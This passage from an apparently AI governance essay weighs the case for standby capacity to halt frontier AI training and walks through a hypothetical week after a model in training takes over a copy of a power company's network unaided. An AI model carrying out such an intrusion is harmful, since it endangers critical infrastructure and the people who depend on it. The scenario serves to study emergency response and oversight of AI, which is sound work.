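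### Is standby capacity neutral?

As Barnett and Scher point out, building the ability to halt AI does not commit anyone to using it. But having that ability would still change how people behave.

Critics could argue that preparing for a halt signals an intention to stop. Companies that expected a halt might rush to finish large training runs first, as the nuclear powers did with their tests in 1958. China might see chip tracking as a permanent tool for enforcing American export controls, even if the US government said it was only for emergencies.

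Governments could also misuse the power to switch off data centres. A president could use it to punish an unfriendly company. Wilkinson and colleagues support emergency powers that start automatically under set conditions, but want judicial limits and strict transparency to prevent abuse.

A third objection is that developers might take greater risks if they believed someone could always stop them in time. This would be especially dangerous if the capacity to stop them didn't work. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit, lists "response capacity exists on paper only" among the main points from the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a recurring event on AI governance.

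Supporters can reply that the capacity is valuable because it makes leaders more willing to act. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise shutting down networks and power supplies to contain a runaway AI if they know that society can cope with the damage. A similar argument applies to a training halt, because a president who knows that inspectors are ready and existing services will keep running has less reason to hesitate.

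The same preparation can make a promise to halt believable. In the earlier example of two alarmed developers, each would stop if it saw at least a 53% chance that the other would. Suppose a Chinese company thinks there is an 80% chance that the US government would want to stop American developers, but only a 50% chance that it could do so in time. The combined chance is 40%, so the Chinese company keeps training. If American preparations raise the chance of stopping them in time to 90%, while the first estimate stays at 80%, the combined chance becomes 72% and the Chinese company stops.

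The supporters' argument is strong, but it is inconsistent with the claim that building standby capacity is neutral. If that capacity makes a halt more likely and more effective, people who think a halt would be a terrible mistake have good reason to oppose building it. Supporters would do better to admit this and argue that the benefit is worth the risk of misuse. They could reduce that risk by requiring a court or a second authority to approve any order, and reduce false comfort by testing the system publicly and publishing the failures.

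### One dangerous result, one week

Suppose an American developer finds that a model still in training can break into power companies' networks. The company, its results and most of the arrangements that help it are invented. In this scenario, the United States has a reporting law, evaluators work inside each company, developers have filed response plans, and a dangerous test result automatically stops training for seven days. The channel with China works, but no treaty provides for a halt.

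| Day | What happens | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The model takes over a copy of a power company's network without human help, and training stops | Automatic short pause |
| Tuesday | The developer reports the result, and an evaluator confirms that the report is complete | Reporting duty and outside evidence |
| Wednesday | Government experts repeat the test, and the model succeeds in six of ten attempts | List of experts and agreed test methods |
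| Thursday | Officials tell power companies which flaws to fix | Contact points |
| Friday | Other American developers run the test, and one of them also pauses | Filed response plans |
| Saturday | Officials consider what to tell China | Incident channel |

By the weekend, the government has confirmed the result, power companies are fixing the flaws, and one other developer has also stopped. Without the arrangements borrowed from emergency response, officials might still be trying to find out what the model could do.

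The incident channel helps less than it seems to. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. A successful test inside a secure laboratory may not qualify, because nobody has been in danger yet. American officials might also fear that an alert would reveal to Chinese spies which company to target, but they can't ask China to stop its own developers if they say nothing.

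On Sunday the president must decide whether to seek a halt by every frontier developer. The developer says better safeguards would make the model safe to finish. Some experts think the next model could attack many networks at once, while others think defenders will keep up. The tests have shown what this model can do, but they can't show what a more capable one would do or whether China would stop too.

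If the president does nothing, the automatic pause ends on Monday and training resumes. The rule could instead keep training stopped until an official approved a restart, which would pressure the developer to prove that its safeguards worked. But the American companies would then wait while Chinese companies trained, and the president would still have to decide how long to accept that.

### Verdicts on the eight lessons

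| Lesson | Verdict for a halt | What a halt would need |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare in advance | Holds | Regular updates, tests and funding |
| Separate informing from acting | Holds | Someone with the authority to order a stop |
| Let outside evidence count | Holds if changed | Evaluators and protected employees inside companies |
| Protect or pay whoever reports or stops | Holds if changed | Rivals that stop too, and money set aside beforehand |
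| Fix triggers beforehand | Holds if changed | An automatic short pause, then a separate decision |
| Begin with like-minded states | Fails | The states that can train frontier models |
| Leave implementation to members without penalties | Fails | Inspections and consequences for cheating |
| Rely on a crisis | Fails | An agreement that doesn't depend on a disaster |
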